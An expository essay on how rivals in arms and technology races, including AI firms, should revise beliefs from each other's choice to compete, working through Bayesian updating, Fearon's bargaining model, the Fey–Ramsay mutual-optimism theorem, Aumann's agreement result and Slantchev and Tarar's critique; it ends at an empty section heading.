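# What a rival's willingness to race reveals: belief revision and mutual optimism in arms and technology races

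## How a rival's choice to compete becomes evidence

In an arms race or a technology race, each side keeps spending for a chance to pull ahead of the other or to reach some goal first. Navies have raced to build battleships, and AI firms now race to train the most capable model. Racing is expensive, and most racers could stop if they wanted to. When a rival carries on, what should the other side conclude about its strength, its aims and how near it thinks the goal is? Once each side has drawn that conclusion about the other, can both still expect to win?

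Most of the theory comes from political scientists who study why wars start and economists who study patent races and auctions. The two fields share a small set of terms.

Private information is what one side knows and the other does not. *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007), by the political scientists Fey and Ramsay, gives the example of German tactics on the eve of the Second World War. A type is one of the possible versions of an actor, defined by what it privately knows or wants. In *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (2019), Fey and Ramsay imagine three types of country facing a new weapon such as poison gas: one that has the gas and can deliver it, one that has only gas masks, and one that has neither. Each country knows its own type and has to guess the other's. Its belief before seeing a piece of evidence is its prior, and its belief afterward is its posterior.

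Most models assume a common prior, meaning that both sides would hold the same beliefs if they had the same information. Two equally trained doctors reading the same chart would give the patient the same odds, so if their odds differ, one must have seen something the other has not. Modellers then look for an equilibrium, which is a plan for every type on each side such that no type would gain by changing its own plan while the others keep to theirs. Each side can learn from its rival's choice because, in equilibrium, it knows which types of rival would race and which would not.

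Common knowledge is something both sides know, know that the other knows, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates it with a class whose instructor will be late. Every student may know this but think that she alone knows. Once somebody says it aloud, each student also knows that the others know. The entry also uses a puzzle to show how much people can learn from what others do or fail to do. Two diners have sauce on their faces, and each can see only the other's face. The cook announces that at least one face is messy and that he will keep ringing a bell until anyone messy has wiped. Neither moves at the first ring. Each then reasons that the other must have seen a messy face, because otherwise she would have known the sauce was on her own and wiped it off. Both reach for a napkin at the second ring. Each diner can infer this only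 because she trusts the other to reason properly, and inferences about a rival depend on the same trust.

### Updating on the choice to race

Suppose a firm thinks its rival is as likely to be strong as weak. It also thinks that a strong rival would pay for another year of racing with probability 0.9, and a weak one with probability 0.3. Out of 100 such rivals, 50 are strong and 45 of those race; 50 are weak and 15 of those race. A rival that races is therefore one of 60, of whom 45 are strong. This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief:

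P(strong, given that it races) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75

A quicker way to calculate the belief is to multiply the odds that the rival is strong, here 1 to 1, by the ratio of the two racing rates, here 3. The odds become 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75. A second, independent round of racing multiplies them by 3 again, giving 9 to 1, or 0.9. A rival's exit should cut the belief from 0.5 to 0.125, because only 5 of the 40 rivals that stop are strong. Before the rival chooses, the firm faces a 60% chance of moving up to 0.75 and a 40% chance of moving down to 0.125, which average out to the 0.5 it started with. If a firm expects its belief to rise on average, its current belief is too low.

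The second step is valid only if the second year of racing is independent evidence. If the rival signed a two-year contract for its laboratories, the second year of racing follows from the first, and the belief should stay at 0.75. Real cases usually fall between full independence and full dependence.

If strong and weak rivals race equally often, the ratio is 1 and racing reveals nothing. The two rates normally differ because racing is costly. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that a signal of strength or determination is informative only if it costs enough that a weaker or less determined state might not send it. Verbal warnings cost too little to meet this condition. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Russia did go on to fight, but the warning barely changed German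 leaders' views because they expected bluster from St Petersburg whether or not Russia meant to fight.

The ratio also falls to 1 when the observer thinks its rival cannot judge their relative strength. Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, describe an actor who is sure that he is stronger and equally sure that his opponent cannot see it. He learns nothing from her willingness to fight, because he would expect it however weak she was.

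### Capable, close or eager

So far "strong" has stood for everything that might keep a rival in the race. There are at least three things it could be: the rival is capable, it thinks the goal is near, or it wants the prize badly. Suppose a rival stays in when its chance of winning, multiplied by the value of the prize, exceeds what it still expects to spend. With invented numbers, and a cost of 10 for each year of racing:

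| Rival | Chance of winning | Value of prize | Years it expects to need | Expected prize against remaining cost | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.2 | 100 | 3 | 20 against 30 | stops |
| More capable | 0.4 | 100 | 3 | 40 against 30 | races |
| Closer to the goal | 0.2 | 100 | 1 | 20 against 10 | races |
| More eager | 0.2 | 200 | 3 | 40 against 30 | races |

An outsider who sees only the last column can rule out the ordinary rival, but needs other evidence, such as whom the rival hires or what it has built, to tell the remaining rows apart. The same problem occurs in the theory of war. Fearon's model measures a state's costs of war relative to what it would gain by winning, so a state that cares more about the issue looks exactly like one with lower costs. Greater strength also raises what a state will demand, just as caring more or having lower costs does.

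The three readings call for different responses. A capable rival lowers one's own chance of winning. An eager rival may not lower it, but will be hard to outlast. If a rival thinks the goal is near and both sides are working on the same technical problem, its confidence suggests that the problem can be solved soon, which is encouraging, but also that little time is left to solve it first.

Theorists say the two sides have interdependent values if the rival's private information affects what the contest is worth to the other side, and private values if it doesn't. Fey and Ramsay (2011) explain in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* that when the uncertainty concerns only the rival's own costs, a country needs to know how likely the rival is to fight, but not which types of rival would do so. When the uncertainty concerns who would win, the country has to consider which types would fight.

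The gas example shows how much this can matter. In Fey and Ramsay's numbers, a country with poison gas wins with probability 0.9 against an unprotected rival, 0.5 against one that also has gas, and 0.3 against one with masks. If the three are equally likely, its overall chance of winning is about 0.57. But if unprotected countries never choose to fight, a gas-armed country that finds its rival willing should rule out the first case and average the other two. Its chance falls to 0.4, even though its own army hasn't changed.

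### The puzzle of costly war

Fearon starts from the fact that war destroys things both sides value. Whatever the outcome, both would have done better to agree on it beforehand and skip the fighting. This is true even when each side expects to gain from the war, so those expectations alone can't explain why they fought. An explanation must also show why two rational sides failed to find a deal that would have left both better off.

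States A and B dispute a prize worth 1. A would win a war with probability p, and war would cost A a and B b, in the same units as the prize. Fighting is then worth p − a to A, so A will accept any share larger than that. Fighting is worth 1 − p − b to B, so B will give up any share smaller than p + b. Both states therefore prefer any division that gives A between p − a and p + b to war. This interval is the bargaining range, and its width is a + b, the total cost of fighting.

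In Fearon's example, two people can split $100 by agreement, or each pay $20 to fight for all of it at even odds. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each of them between $30 and $70. The lecture notes *Partial Information and the Puzzle of War* work through a case in which A wins with probability 2/5 and fighting costs each side 1/5 of the prize. Both sides then prefer any split that gives A between 1/5 and 3/5. This range is as wide as the one in Fearon's example, but it is shifted in B's favour because A is less likely to win.

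The result assumes that the sides can divide the prize and are not risk-seeking. The lecture notes show that, with the same odds and costs, the bargaining range disappears if both nations are risk-seeking enough. Fearon doubts that many leaders are, and points out that states can often make a hard-to-divide prize divisible by adding money or other issues to the deal. He argues instead that states may fight because they have private information and reasons to misrepresent it, or because they cannot commit to a bargain.

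The historian Geoffrey Blainey had offered a simpler answer in *The Causes of War*: "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength." If both are confident of winning, each demands more than the other will give. In the $100 example, two people who are each certain of winning value fighting at $80, and no split of $100 gives both of them that much. The 1904 war between Russia and Japan looks like a case of this. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while Japan's chief of staff gave Japan a 50% chance if it attacked at once. These estimates add up to about 150%, but the two sides' true chances can only add up to 100%.

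Fearon accepts that such disagreements happen but finds Blainey's account of them unsatisfying. Blainey traced them to national moods and a refusal to face facts, which may well be right but does not explain how rational leaders could disagree. Rational leaders with a common prior can disagree only if they have different information. Japan had information that Russia lacked, since its intelligence service knew the Russian forces in the region well and its leaders knew what a decade of reform had done for their own army. But a rational Russian leader should have known that Japan might be concealing information, and so should have trusted his own estimate less.

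Disagreement about strength is not necessary for war, either, because two states can agree on the odds and still fight if one misjudges how much the other cares. *Partial Information and the Puzzle of War* models one nation seizing territory and another deciding whether to resist. If the first nation is unsure only about the other's costs, the average probability of war is about 0.21. If it is also unsure about the other's estimate of its own strength, the probability rises to about 0.34. The second calculation leaves out the inference discussed here, because the seizing nation does not revise its estimate of its own chances when the other proves willing to fight.

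### What counts as mutual optimism

Political scientists call Blainey's situation mutual optimism and define it in two main ways. When the peaceful alternative is fixed, such as keeping the present border, mutual optimism means that each side, given its own information, prefers fighting to that alternative (Fey and Ramsay 2011). When the sides can bargain over terms, it means that the bargaining range computed from their separate beliefs is empty, because what the two expect from fighting, after costs, adds up to more than the whole prize.

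The same pair of rivals can be mutually optimistic under one definition but not the other. Suppose one side expects fighting to be worth 0.9 and the other expects 0.3. No division satisfies both, so the bargaining range is empty. But if the fixed alternative is an even split, the second side would rather take its half than fight, and only the first side counts as optimistic. Neither definition requires both sides to think they will probably win.

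A looser test requires only that the two estimated chances of victory add up to more than 1, and ignores the cost of fighting. *Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining Model of War* (Fey and Ramsay, 2016) gives an example in which each country's strength is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the stronger side wins somewhat more often, and war costs each side a tenth of the prize. Half of all possible pairs of countries pass the looser test. Once the cost of fighting is counted, the bargaining range is empty for only 2% of all pairs, those in which both countries are close to maximum strength.

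These definitions all concern what each side believes before it draws any conclusion from the other's choice. They leave open whether two confident rivals should stay confident once each discovers that the other is willing to fight. Fey and Ramsay (2007) prove that such confidence cannot lead rational rivals with a common prior to war if either could insist on settling.

### How a race differs from a war

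In the simplest models of war, each side chooses once and the fighting determines the outcome. A race lasts for years, and each side decides again with every budget whether to stay in. Each decision to stay gives the other side new evidence about its rival, though this is seldom independent of the evidence from earlier decisions. The passage of time is also evidence, because a goal that nobody has reached after ten years of trying is probably harder than it looked at the start.

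War is also hard to miss, whereas a racer can often enter, speed up or drop out in secret. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a model of competing AI firms, assumes that rivals see a firm's internal capabilities only after a delay, when the firm deploys them. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before anyone responds. During that delay, a quiet rival may have slowed down or may have a better system it has not released. A central concern of Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) is how quickly firms can monitor each other. In its model, two firms respond to news of each other's progress, and a firm that stops can never start again.

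Finally, the prize may not exist. In a war, one side's defeat is the other's victory, so their true chances of winning add up to 1, but in a race both sides can fail. Suppose both sides correctly believe there is a 60% chance that anyone can reach the goal. Their true chances of winning then add up to at most 0.6. If each puts its own chance at 0.45, the total of 0.9 would not be a sign of overoptimism in a war, but in this race the two estimates cannot both be right. Because the prize may not exist, a rival's presence is encouraging as well as threatening. It suggests that somebody with different information also thinks the prize is real. This encouragement can be misleading. In what is known as the survivor's curse, a racer that stayed in partly because its rival did may regret it when the rival's exit reveals that the rival was less hopeful than the racer had supposed.

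## Why two rational rivals cannot both agree to fight

Fey and Ramsay open their 2007 argument with a game of dice. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. They then announce at the same time whether they want to play. If both agree, each pays a cost c, which is less than 1/6, and the player with the higher number wins 1 from the other. If they tie, neither wins anything from the other. If either declines to play, both get 0.

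If Alice looks only at her own number, a 4 seems high enough to play. It beats three of Bob's six possible numbers and loses to two, so she expects to gain 1/6, which is more than the cost. With a 3 she would expect to lose 1/6 and pay the cost as well, so she agrees to play only with a 4, 5 or 6. If Bob thinks the same way, they play a quarter of the time, and whenever they do, both expect to win more than the cost. They can't both be right, because whatever one wins the other loses.

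Alice's mistake is to treat Bob's number as equally likely to be anything from 1 to 6. Her answer makes no difference unless he agrees, so she should work out how she would do against the numbers on which he agrees. Her expected gain then depends on how choosy he is:

| Bob agrees on | Alice has a 4 | Alice has a 5 | Alice has a 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| any number | 1/6 − c | 1/2 − c | 5/6 − c |
| 4, 5 or 6 | −2/3 − c | −c | 2/3 − c |
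| 5 or 6 | −1 − c | −1/2 − c | 1/2 − c |
| 6 only | −1 − c | −1 − c | −c |

If Bob agrees only on 4, 5 or 6, a 4 can tie at best, so Alice stops agreeing on it. Bob reasons the same way, so both now agree only on a 5 or a 6. A 5 can then no longer win, so they stop agreeing on that too. (A 5 was already a bad bet one round earlier, because it would have won, tied and lost equally often, and Alice would have expected to lose c.) That leaves only players with a 6, who would each pay c for a certain tie. So Alice and Bob never play, whatever they roll.

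One player may still be willing to fight, but the two cannot both agree to it. If Bob always declines, Alice's answer has no effect, so with a 6 she may as well agree.

### The theorem and its proof

Fey and Ramsay then replace the dice with two countries, each with a secret report on the quality of its own troops. In a version with invented numbers, each country's troops are equally likely to be good or poor. Equal armies have even odds, and a good army beats a poor one with probability 0.8. If they fight, each side loses the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize. Either side can insist on an even split instead.

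A country with good troops puts its chance of winning at 0.65, halfway between 0.5 and 0.8. Fighting then seems worth 0.55, more than the 0.5 it would get by settling. If both countries have good troops, both are optimistic, and their estimates add up to 1.3. But a country with poor troops would rather settle, so, as in the poison-gas example, a rival's willingness to fight shows that its troops are good. Each country then lowers its estimate to 0.5, which makes fighting worth only 0.4, and both settle.

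Fey and Ramsay prove that this happens in every situation that meets the following conditions:

- The two countries have a common prior.
- Each draws every correct conclusion from what it observes.
- War is a public event, so that when it comes both sides know it.
- War happens only if both stand firm.
- Either side can secure a settlement instead, and its terms do not depend on what anyone does in the crisis.
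- A settlement divides the whole prize, while war costs both sides something.

Under these conditions no equilibrium includes a war. This holds even if the settlement terms depend on the countries' true strength, and even if each side has private information about those terms and its costs as well as its chances of winning. It also holds if bargaining is costly, as long as war costs more.

The proof is by contradiction and starts from the assumption that war occurs in some equilibrium. Let W be the set of situations in which it occurs. Country 1 usually can't tell exactly which situation it is in, but because war is public, it knows when it is in W. Its information therefore divides W into separate groups. It knows which group it is in, but can't tell the situations within a group apart.

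Within each group, country 1 must expect at least as much from fighting as from settling, or it would have settled. So its average chance of winning in that group is at least its average share of a settlement plus its average cost of war. Since this is true of every group, it is also true of all of W, once we weight each group by its probability. Writing p for the average chance of winning over W, r for the average share and c for the average cost:

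p₁ ≥ r₁ + c₁

The same reasoning applied to country 2 gives p₂ ≥ r₂ + c₂. Adding the two:

p₁ + p₂ ≥ r₁ + r₂ + c₁ + c₂

One side or the other wins any war, so the left-hand side is 1. A settlement divides the whole prize, so the two shares on the right also add up to 1. That leaves 1 ≥ 1 + c₁ + c₂, which is false because war is costly.

The last step relies on the common prior. Because both countries weight the situations in W by the same probabilities, their average chances of winning must add up to 1. If each used its own weights, the total could exceed 1.

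Fey and Ramsay chose the conditions about settlement to isolate mutual optimism from other causes of war. Under these conditions, a country that isn't optimistic can always settle, and will, so mutual optimism is the only possible cause left. Having shown that it can't produce a war, they suggest looking elsewhere for the causes of actual wars. For 1914 they point to the German chief of staff, Moltke, who wanted to fight Russia before it grew stronger. But Slantchev and Tarar reject the conditions about settlement as indefensible. Debs (2020), in *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis*, defends mutual optimism as a rationalist explanation once we recognise how hard it is to infer an enemy's motives.

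### Agreeing to disagree

The averaging step in the proof predates the theory of war. Aumann (1976) used it in *Agreeing to Disagree* to prove that two people with a common prior cannot assign different probabilities to an event if those probabilities are common knowledge, even if their evidence is completely different.

Suppose it is common knowledge that the first person's probability for an event is q₁ and the second's is q₂. Take the set of situations that they commonly know to contain the truth. The first person's information divides this set into groups, and the event's probability must be q₁ in every group, or q₁ would not be common knowledge. The probability over the whole set is an average of the probabilities in the groups, so it is also q₁. By the same reasoning, it is q₂. Under a common prior the event has only one probability over that set, so q₁ and q₂ are equal.

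It isn't enough for each person to know the other's probability. Aumann shows this with four equally likely situations, here called K, L, M and N. Suppose a new engine works in K and N and fails in L and M. Alice can tell whether the true situation is one of K and L or one of M and N. Bob can tell only whether it is N. The true situation is K.

Alice gives the engine a probability of 1/2. Bob has ruled out N, so he gives it 1/3. Alice knows Bob's number, because he would say 1/3 in L as well as in K. Bob knows Alice's number, because she would say 1/2 in every situation. They know that they disagree, and neither has made a mistake. But Bob's number is not common knowledge, because as far as he knows the truth could be M, and in M Alice could not tell whether his number was 1/3 or 1.

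The disagreement ends once they start talking. Bob says "1/3", so both now know that N is false and that the other knows it. Alice's estimate is still 1/2, but Bob now learns something when she says it. If the truth were M, she would now be certain that the engine fails and would have said 0. Bob can therefore rule out M, which leaves K and L, and he moves to 1/2.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that such an exchange always ends in agreement after finitely many rounds if the two people share a prior and each has finitely many possible pieces of information. They also constructed, for any number of rounds, a case in which both people repeat the same conflicting probabilities until the last round and then agree. Each repetition rules out some situations, as Alice's second "1/2" did, even though neither probability changes.

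Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) later proved in *Rational Dialogues* that any finite sequence of stated probabilities can be the start of a rational dialogue, except that if one person claims to be certain, the other has to agree at once. In one of their examples, two people agree on a probability of 1/4 for four turns running and then both jump to 3/4. Each time one of them repeats "1/4", the other can rule out situations in which the speaker would have been certain. So if two rivals stick to clashing estimates for years, an observer cannot tell from those estimates alone that either is irrational.

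Two people can also agree without pooling their evidence. If Alice and Bob each toss a coin in secret and then estimate the chance that the two coins match, both will say 1/2. They agree at once and learn nothing, though showing each other the coins would settle the question. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found in 1982 that such cases are rare, and that one exchange of probabilities nearly always brings two people to the belief they would have reached by sharing their evidence. A rival can usually infer the evidence behind an exact probability, but can infer much less from a decision to race.

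Aumann gives an example of two people who can't tell how much evidence the other has. They start with no idea how biased a coin is and toss it separately. If each tosses it once, and one gets heads and the other tails, the first estimates a 2/3 chance of heads on the next toss and the second estimates 1/3. When they hear each other's estimates, both move to 1/2. But a person who got three heads in four tosses would also estimate 2/3, and one who got one head in four would estimate 1/3. If neither knows how many tosses the other made, each may be inclined to trust their own estimate more, and they may need further exchanges before they agree. A firm has the same difficulty with a competitor, whose confidence might rest on one good test or on fifty.

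### From words to bets

Aumann's theorem applies to people who tell each other their probabilities and believe what they hear, but rivals seldom do either. Fey and Ramsay criticize earlier writers on war, including Fearon, for considering only whether the two sides' beliefs were common knowledge. Their own theorem requires only that the war itself be common knowledge.

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, had already made this move from beliefs to actions. They ask what a grain trader should do after receiving a private crop report halfway through the growing season. Suppose the traders have already shared out their risks as well as they can. The only reason left to trade is to win a bet, and anyone willing to take the other side must think he will win it. Milgrom and Stokey prove that if the traders are risk-averse and agree on how to interpret any piece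 of evidence, new private information can never lead them to trade. The economist Milton Harris called this the Groucho Marx Theorem, after the comedian's refusal to join any club that would have him as a member.

They illustrate it with a bet in which the obvious inference isn't enough. In terms of the harvest, trader 1 bets a dollar that it will be good, and trader 2 bets a dollar that it will be bad. There are five possible signals about the crop, and each signal and outcome occur together with these probabilities:

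| Signal | Good harvest | Bad harvest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 15% |
| 3 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 15% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 20% |

Trader 1 can't tell signal 1 from signal 2, or signal 3 from signal 4. Trader 2 can't tell 2 from 3, or 4 from 5. Suppose the signal is 3. Trader 1 knows it is 3 or 4, so he thinks a good harvest is twice as likely as a bad one. Trader 2 knows it is 2 or 3, so he thinks a bad harvest is twice as likely as a good one. If each considers only his own evidence, they bet.

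A more careful trader 1 asks what he could learn from trader 2's acceptance. If the signal is 3, trader 2 will like the bet. If it is 4, trader 2 will know only that it is 4 or 5, which makes a bad harvest slightly more likely than a good one, so he will also like the bet. Trader 1 concludes that he can learn nothing from trader 2's acceptance, and bets. Trader 2 reasons the same way and also bets.

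Trader 1 has forgotten that trader 2 is also drawing inferences. At signal 5, trader 1 would know that the harvest was probably bad and would refuse. So when trader 2 knows that the signal is 4 or 5, he should realise that trader 1 will take the bet only at 4, where a good harvest is three times as likely as a bad one. Trader 2 should therefore refuse, which means he can be accepting only if the signal is 3, where the chances are exactly even. If trader 1 dislikes risk even slightly, or has to pay anything to bet, he should decline.

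War resembles a bet in which both sides lose something whoever wins. Milgrom and Stokey compare betting with a fixed alternative, in which each side keeps what it has. Fey and Ramsay allow the alternative to be uncertain too, since a country may not know what terms it would get if it didn't fight.

### How much error the result can survive

Leaders don't always reason this carefully. Fey and Ramsay extend the theorem to some leaders who fail to notice silence or who ignore bad news. Suppose a spy will send a message if the enemy is weak and nothing if it is strong. A perfectly rational leader who gets no message infers that the enemy is strong. A leader who doesn't notice the silence, or who refuses to accept the bad news it implies, learns that the enemy is weak when the message comes but stays unsure when it doesn't.

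They find that war still does not occur if the leaders' errors stay within two limits. First, a leader must be "nondeluded", meaning that the leader never rules out the truth. Second, the lists of possibilities a leader considers in different situations must be nested, meaning that for any two lists, either they have nothing in common or one contains the other. The inattentive leader stays within these limits, because "weak" is contained in "weak or strong". The proof then works much as before, using only the largest lists, which don't overlap.

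The idea of nested lists comes from *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus* (Geanakoplos 2021), which first circulated in 1989. The paper shows why someone who ignores bad news need not be easy to exploit. Suppose such a bettor wins 1 in a good situation and loses 2 in an equally likely bad one. In the bad situation, he can't tell which situation he is in, so he expects to lose on average and declines. He therefore bets only when the news is good, and nobody should bet against him. If he stood to lose only 1/2 in the bad situation, he would bet in both, but the bet would then favour him on average, so again nobody should take the other side.

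The result does not cover every leader who ignores bad news. Geanakoplos considers someone who receives reports on two separate subjects, remembering good reports and disregarding bad ones. If only the first report is good, the person thinks either both are good or only the first is. If only the second is good, the person thinks either both are good or only the second is. These two sets of possibilities overlap, but neither contains the other, so they aren't nested.

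An example in the appendix to Fey and Ramsay has the same structure, and it ends in war. It can be described in terms of two reports on country 1's forces. Country 1 wins if both reports are good and loses if either is bad. Excluding a further situation in which both sides know where they stand and do not fight, the probabilities are 3/7 that both reports are good, 2/7 that only the first is, and 2/7 that only the second is. Country 2 cannot tell these three cases apart, so it correctly gives itself a 4/7 chance of winning. Country 1 is certain of victory when both reports are good. When one is bad, it ignores the bad report and gives itself a 3/5 chance, though it is bound to lose.

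Suppose either country could get an even split instead of fighting, and war lowers each side's payoff by 0.05. Country 2 expects about 0.52 from fighting and country 1 expects at least 0.55, so they fight in all three situations. The proof fails because country 1 counts the favourable situation three times, once when it is true and once in each of the two situations where a report is bad.

War can also become possible again if a leader rules out the truth altogether and is sure of victory where defeat is certain. Geanakoplos describes a subtler failure. A bettor loses 2 in situations a and b and wins 3 in situation c, and all three are equally likely. In a and c he learns nothing, so the bet looks slightly bad and he declines. In b he learns only that the situation isn't a, so the bet looks good and he takes it. He therefore bets only in b, where he always loses, because he doesn't realize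 that he would decline the bet in c. Fey and Ramsay's requirement that war be public excludes this case, because a leader who knows that war has come also knows that he is in one of the situations in which he fights.

Errors of this kind are hard to separate from differences in prior belief. Fey and Ramsay prove that for any game between error-prone players with a common prior, there is an equivalent game between rational players with different priors, and vice versa. The limits on error are therefore also limits on how far two rational rivals' priors can differ before war becomes possible again.

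### Which conditions a race meets

A race needs at least two participants, so it meets the condition that both sides must take part. War often does not, because one country can usually attack another that would rather settle. Fey and Ramsay (2011) show that when either side can start a war on its own, war and mutual optimism can each occur without the other.

Participation in a race is often secret, and this matters more than secrecy does in the dice game. Alice can reason as if Bob has agreed even before she hears his answer, because her own answer has no effect if he declines. A laboratory's spending matters whether or not its rival is still racing. If the rival has quietly stopped, the laboratory may take the prize alone, so it has to allow for both possibilities. Suppose that laboratories, like the armies above, are equally likely to have good or poor results, that those with poor results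 have secretly dropped out, and that someone will certainly reach the goal. A laboratory with good results is then equally likely to face an equal or nobody, so its chance of winning is 0.75. Two such laboratories can both hold that estimate, correctly given what each can see, even though their estimates add up to 1.5. Once each sees that the other is still racing, both should lower their estimates to 0.5.

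The condition about settlement is even harder to meet. Fey and Ramsay imagine two countries on the brink of war with a hot line between them. If both know that they are about to fight, at least one would rather call and make an offer that the other would accept. A racer can always stop, but that doesn't secure a settlement, because the rival may carry on and take everything.

In one of Fey and Ramsay's own examples, two sides fight even though neither is optimistic. There is no private information, and each side has an even chance of winning a prize worth 1. Fighting reduces each side's payoff by c, which is less than 1/2. If both negotiate, they split the prize. If only one negotiates, it gets nothing and the other gets everything. Standing firm is better whatever the other side does. It yields 1 instead of 1/2 if the other side negotiates, and 1/2 − c instead of 0 if the other side stands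 firm, so both stand firm and fight.

The proof also gives a threshold between nothing and a fair share. The two settlement shares can be replaced with what each side could be sure of keeping if it withdrew while its rival went on. The contradiction still follows if those two amounts add up to more than the total expected winnings from racing minus both sides' costs. If somebody is sure to win the prize and racing costs each side 0.1, the sum must exceed 0.8. If there is only a 60% chance that anyone reaches the goal, it must exceed 0.4. A firm that could still sell a decent second-best product after dropping out might keep enough to meet this condition, but a state that expects the winner to dominate it would not.

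How much a rival reveals by racing also depends on what it would get by withdrawing. If the prize is worth 1 and racing costs 0.1, a rival that races when it could have withdrawn with half the prize shows that it believes its chance of winning is above 0.6. If withdrawing would have left it with nothing, racing shows only that it believes its chance is above 0.1.

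## What a refused offer reveals, and when confidence survives it

Fey and Ramsay's 2007 theorem assumes that either side can secure a peace whose terms do not depend on anything done in the crisis. Slantchev and Tarar argue that the result comes from this assumption and has nothing to do with optimism. In their example, neither state has private information. War would leave each with the equivalent of 1/4 of a prize, while the settlement gives 4/5 to the first state and 1/5 to the second. The second state would do better by fighting, but in the theorem's setting war happens only if both sides choose it, so the first state can decline and the second gets only 1/5. Slantchev and Tarar think no model of a crisis should work like this. A state that prefers war to the peace on offer can usually start one, so anyone who wants to prevent it has to offer better terms.

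Keeping the peace then requires a concession, and a state that doesn't know how strong its rival is doesn't know how large that concession must be. It may find out only when the rival turns an offer down.

### The risk-return trade-off

Slantchev and Tarar use a standard model in which one state makes a single offer of a share of a prize, and its rival either accepts or goes to war. The rival knows whether it is strong or weak. The offerer doesn't, and believes the rival is strong with probability q. A strong rival would win a war with probability ph and a weak one with probability pw. War costs the rival cD and the offerer cS, in units of the prize. A strong rival therefore accepts any share of at least ph − cD, and a weak one any share of at least pw − cD.

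Only those two amounts are worth offering. Anything in between gives a weak rival more than it needs and still fails to satisfy a strong one, and anything lower makes war certain. Suppose ph is 3/4, pw is 1/4, and war costs each side 0.1:

| Offer to the rival | Offerer's payoff if the rival is weak | Offerer's payoff if the rival is strong |
|---|---|---|
| Generous (0.65) | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Low (0.15) | 0.85 | 0.15, after a war |

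Compared with the generous offer, the low one earns the offerer 0.5 more if the rival is weak and 0.2 less if it is strong. In general the gain is ph − pw and the loss is cD + cS, so the low offer is better when

(1 − q)(ph − pw) > q(cD + cS)

This is true whenever q is below a threshold k:

k = (ph − pw) / (ph − pw + cD + cS) = 0.5 / 0.7 ≈ 0.71

So an offerer that thinks its rival is 70% likely to be strong may still make an offer that a strong rival will refuse. Political scientists call this choice the risk-return trade-off. Costlier wars make offerers more careful. If war cost each side 0.25, the threshold would fall to 0.5.

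Slantchev and Tarar call the offerer optimistic when q is below k, and the rival optimistic when it is strong. In their terms, war occurs when both sides are optimistic and never otherwise.

The offerer knows beforehand that only a strong rival would refuse, so it values the war that would follow a refusal at 0.15, the value of a war against a strong rival. Alice, in the dice game, could reason the same way and lose nothing by declining to play, but the offerer can avoid the risk of war only by giving up 0.65, which is 0.5 more than a weak rival would have accepted.

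### Whether hope survives a refusal

Fey and Ramsay had argued in 2007 that wars in such models are not really due to mutual optimism, because the offerer is no longer optimistic when the war begins. It learns from the refusal that the rival is strong. It would now rather give up 0.65 and keep 0.35 than fight for 0.15, and it fights only because the model allows no second offer.

Slantchev and Tarar reply that a refusal reveals this much only when there are just two types. They add a moderately strong rival, which wins with probability 1/2 and accepts 0.4. Suppose the offerer gives a probability of 0.3 to a very strong rival, 1/3 to a moderately strong one, and the remaining 0.37 or so to a weak one. Its three sensible offers then have these expected payoffs:

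| Offer to the rival | Who accepts | Payoff at the start | Payoff after a refusal of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | all three | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.40 | weak and moderately strong | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| 0.15 | weak only | 0.49 | 0.28 |

The lowest offer is best at the start. If the rival refuses it, the offerer can rule out only the weak type, and its belief that the rival is very strong rises from 0.3 to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.333), or about 0.47. But the most generous offer becomes best only when that belief passes 5/9, or about 0.56, which comes from applying the formula for k to the two remaining types. The refusal therefore makes the offerer less confident, but given one more chance it would still risk war by offering 0.4, which a very strong rival would also refuse.

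This calculation assumes that the rival does not expect a second offer. A weak rival that expected an offer of 0.4 to follow would refuse 0.15 and wait, so the refusal would reveal much less. A refusal is informative only if refusing would leave a weak rival worse off than accepting.

A defender of the theorem could also say that enough refusals would leave only the very strong type. Slantchev and Tarar accept this, but say it leaves out the hard part, which is how the offerer loses its optimism. In their view, a refusal is informative because it carries a risk of war.

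### The hotline argument

Fey and Ramsay used the hot line to argue that two countries about to go to war could always avoid it by talking. Slantchev and Tarar put the hot line into a model. Each time the rival refuses an offer, the side that made it can let the refusal stand, which means war, or keep talking and make another offer. The existing division stays in place while they talk.

Suppose the rival now holds only 0.1 of the prize and could get 0.15 by fighting if it is weak, or 0.65 if it is strong. The offerer holds 0.9 and can keep it by talking forever, so it never concedes anything. Peace lasts, but on terms the rival finds worse than war, and a real state in its position would attack. The rival's strength doesn't affect the outcome, and its refusals reveal nothing, because the offerer never proposes anything that even a weak rival would prefer to fighting. Slantchev and Tarar call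 the result silly and blame the hot line.

They conclude that talks need a point after which refusal means war. That seems right, but it doesn't follow that this point has to come after the first refusal, and its timing affects how much the offerer can learn before it is too late. A race has no such point. A firm can keep its competitor talking for years while the competitor's engineers go on working.

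Slantchev and Tarar also doubt that theorems about trade, such as Milgrom and Stokey's, apply to crises. In their analogy, a handshake seals either a trade or a war. A trader offers his hand only if he thinks he has the better side of the deal, because he gains nothing by pretending and the other trader might accept. His offer is therefore good evidence of his confidence. In a crisis, however, a weak state may offer its hand in the hope that the other side will make concessions instead of shaking it. The other state can learn something only by starting to offer its own hand, which makes bluffing dangerous enough to deter some weak rivals.

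### The dispute over "optimism"

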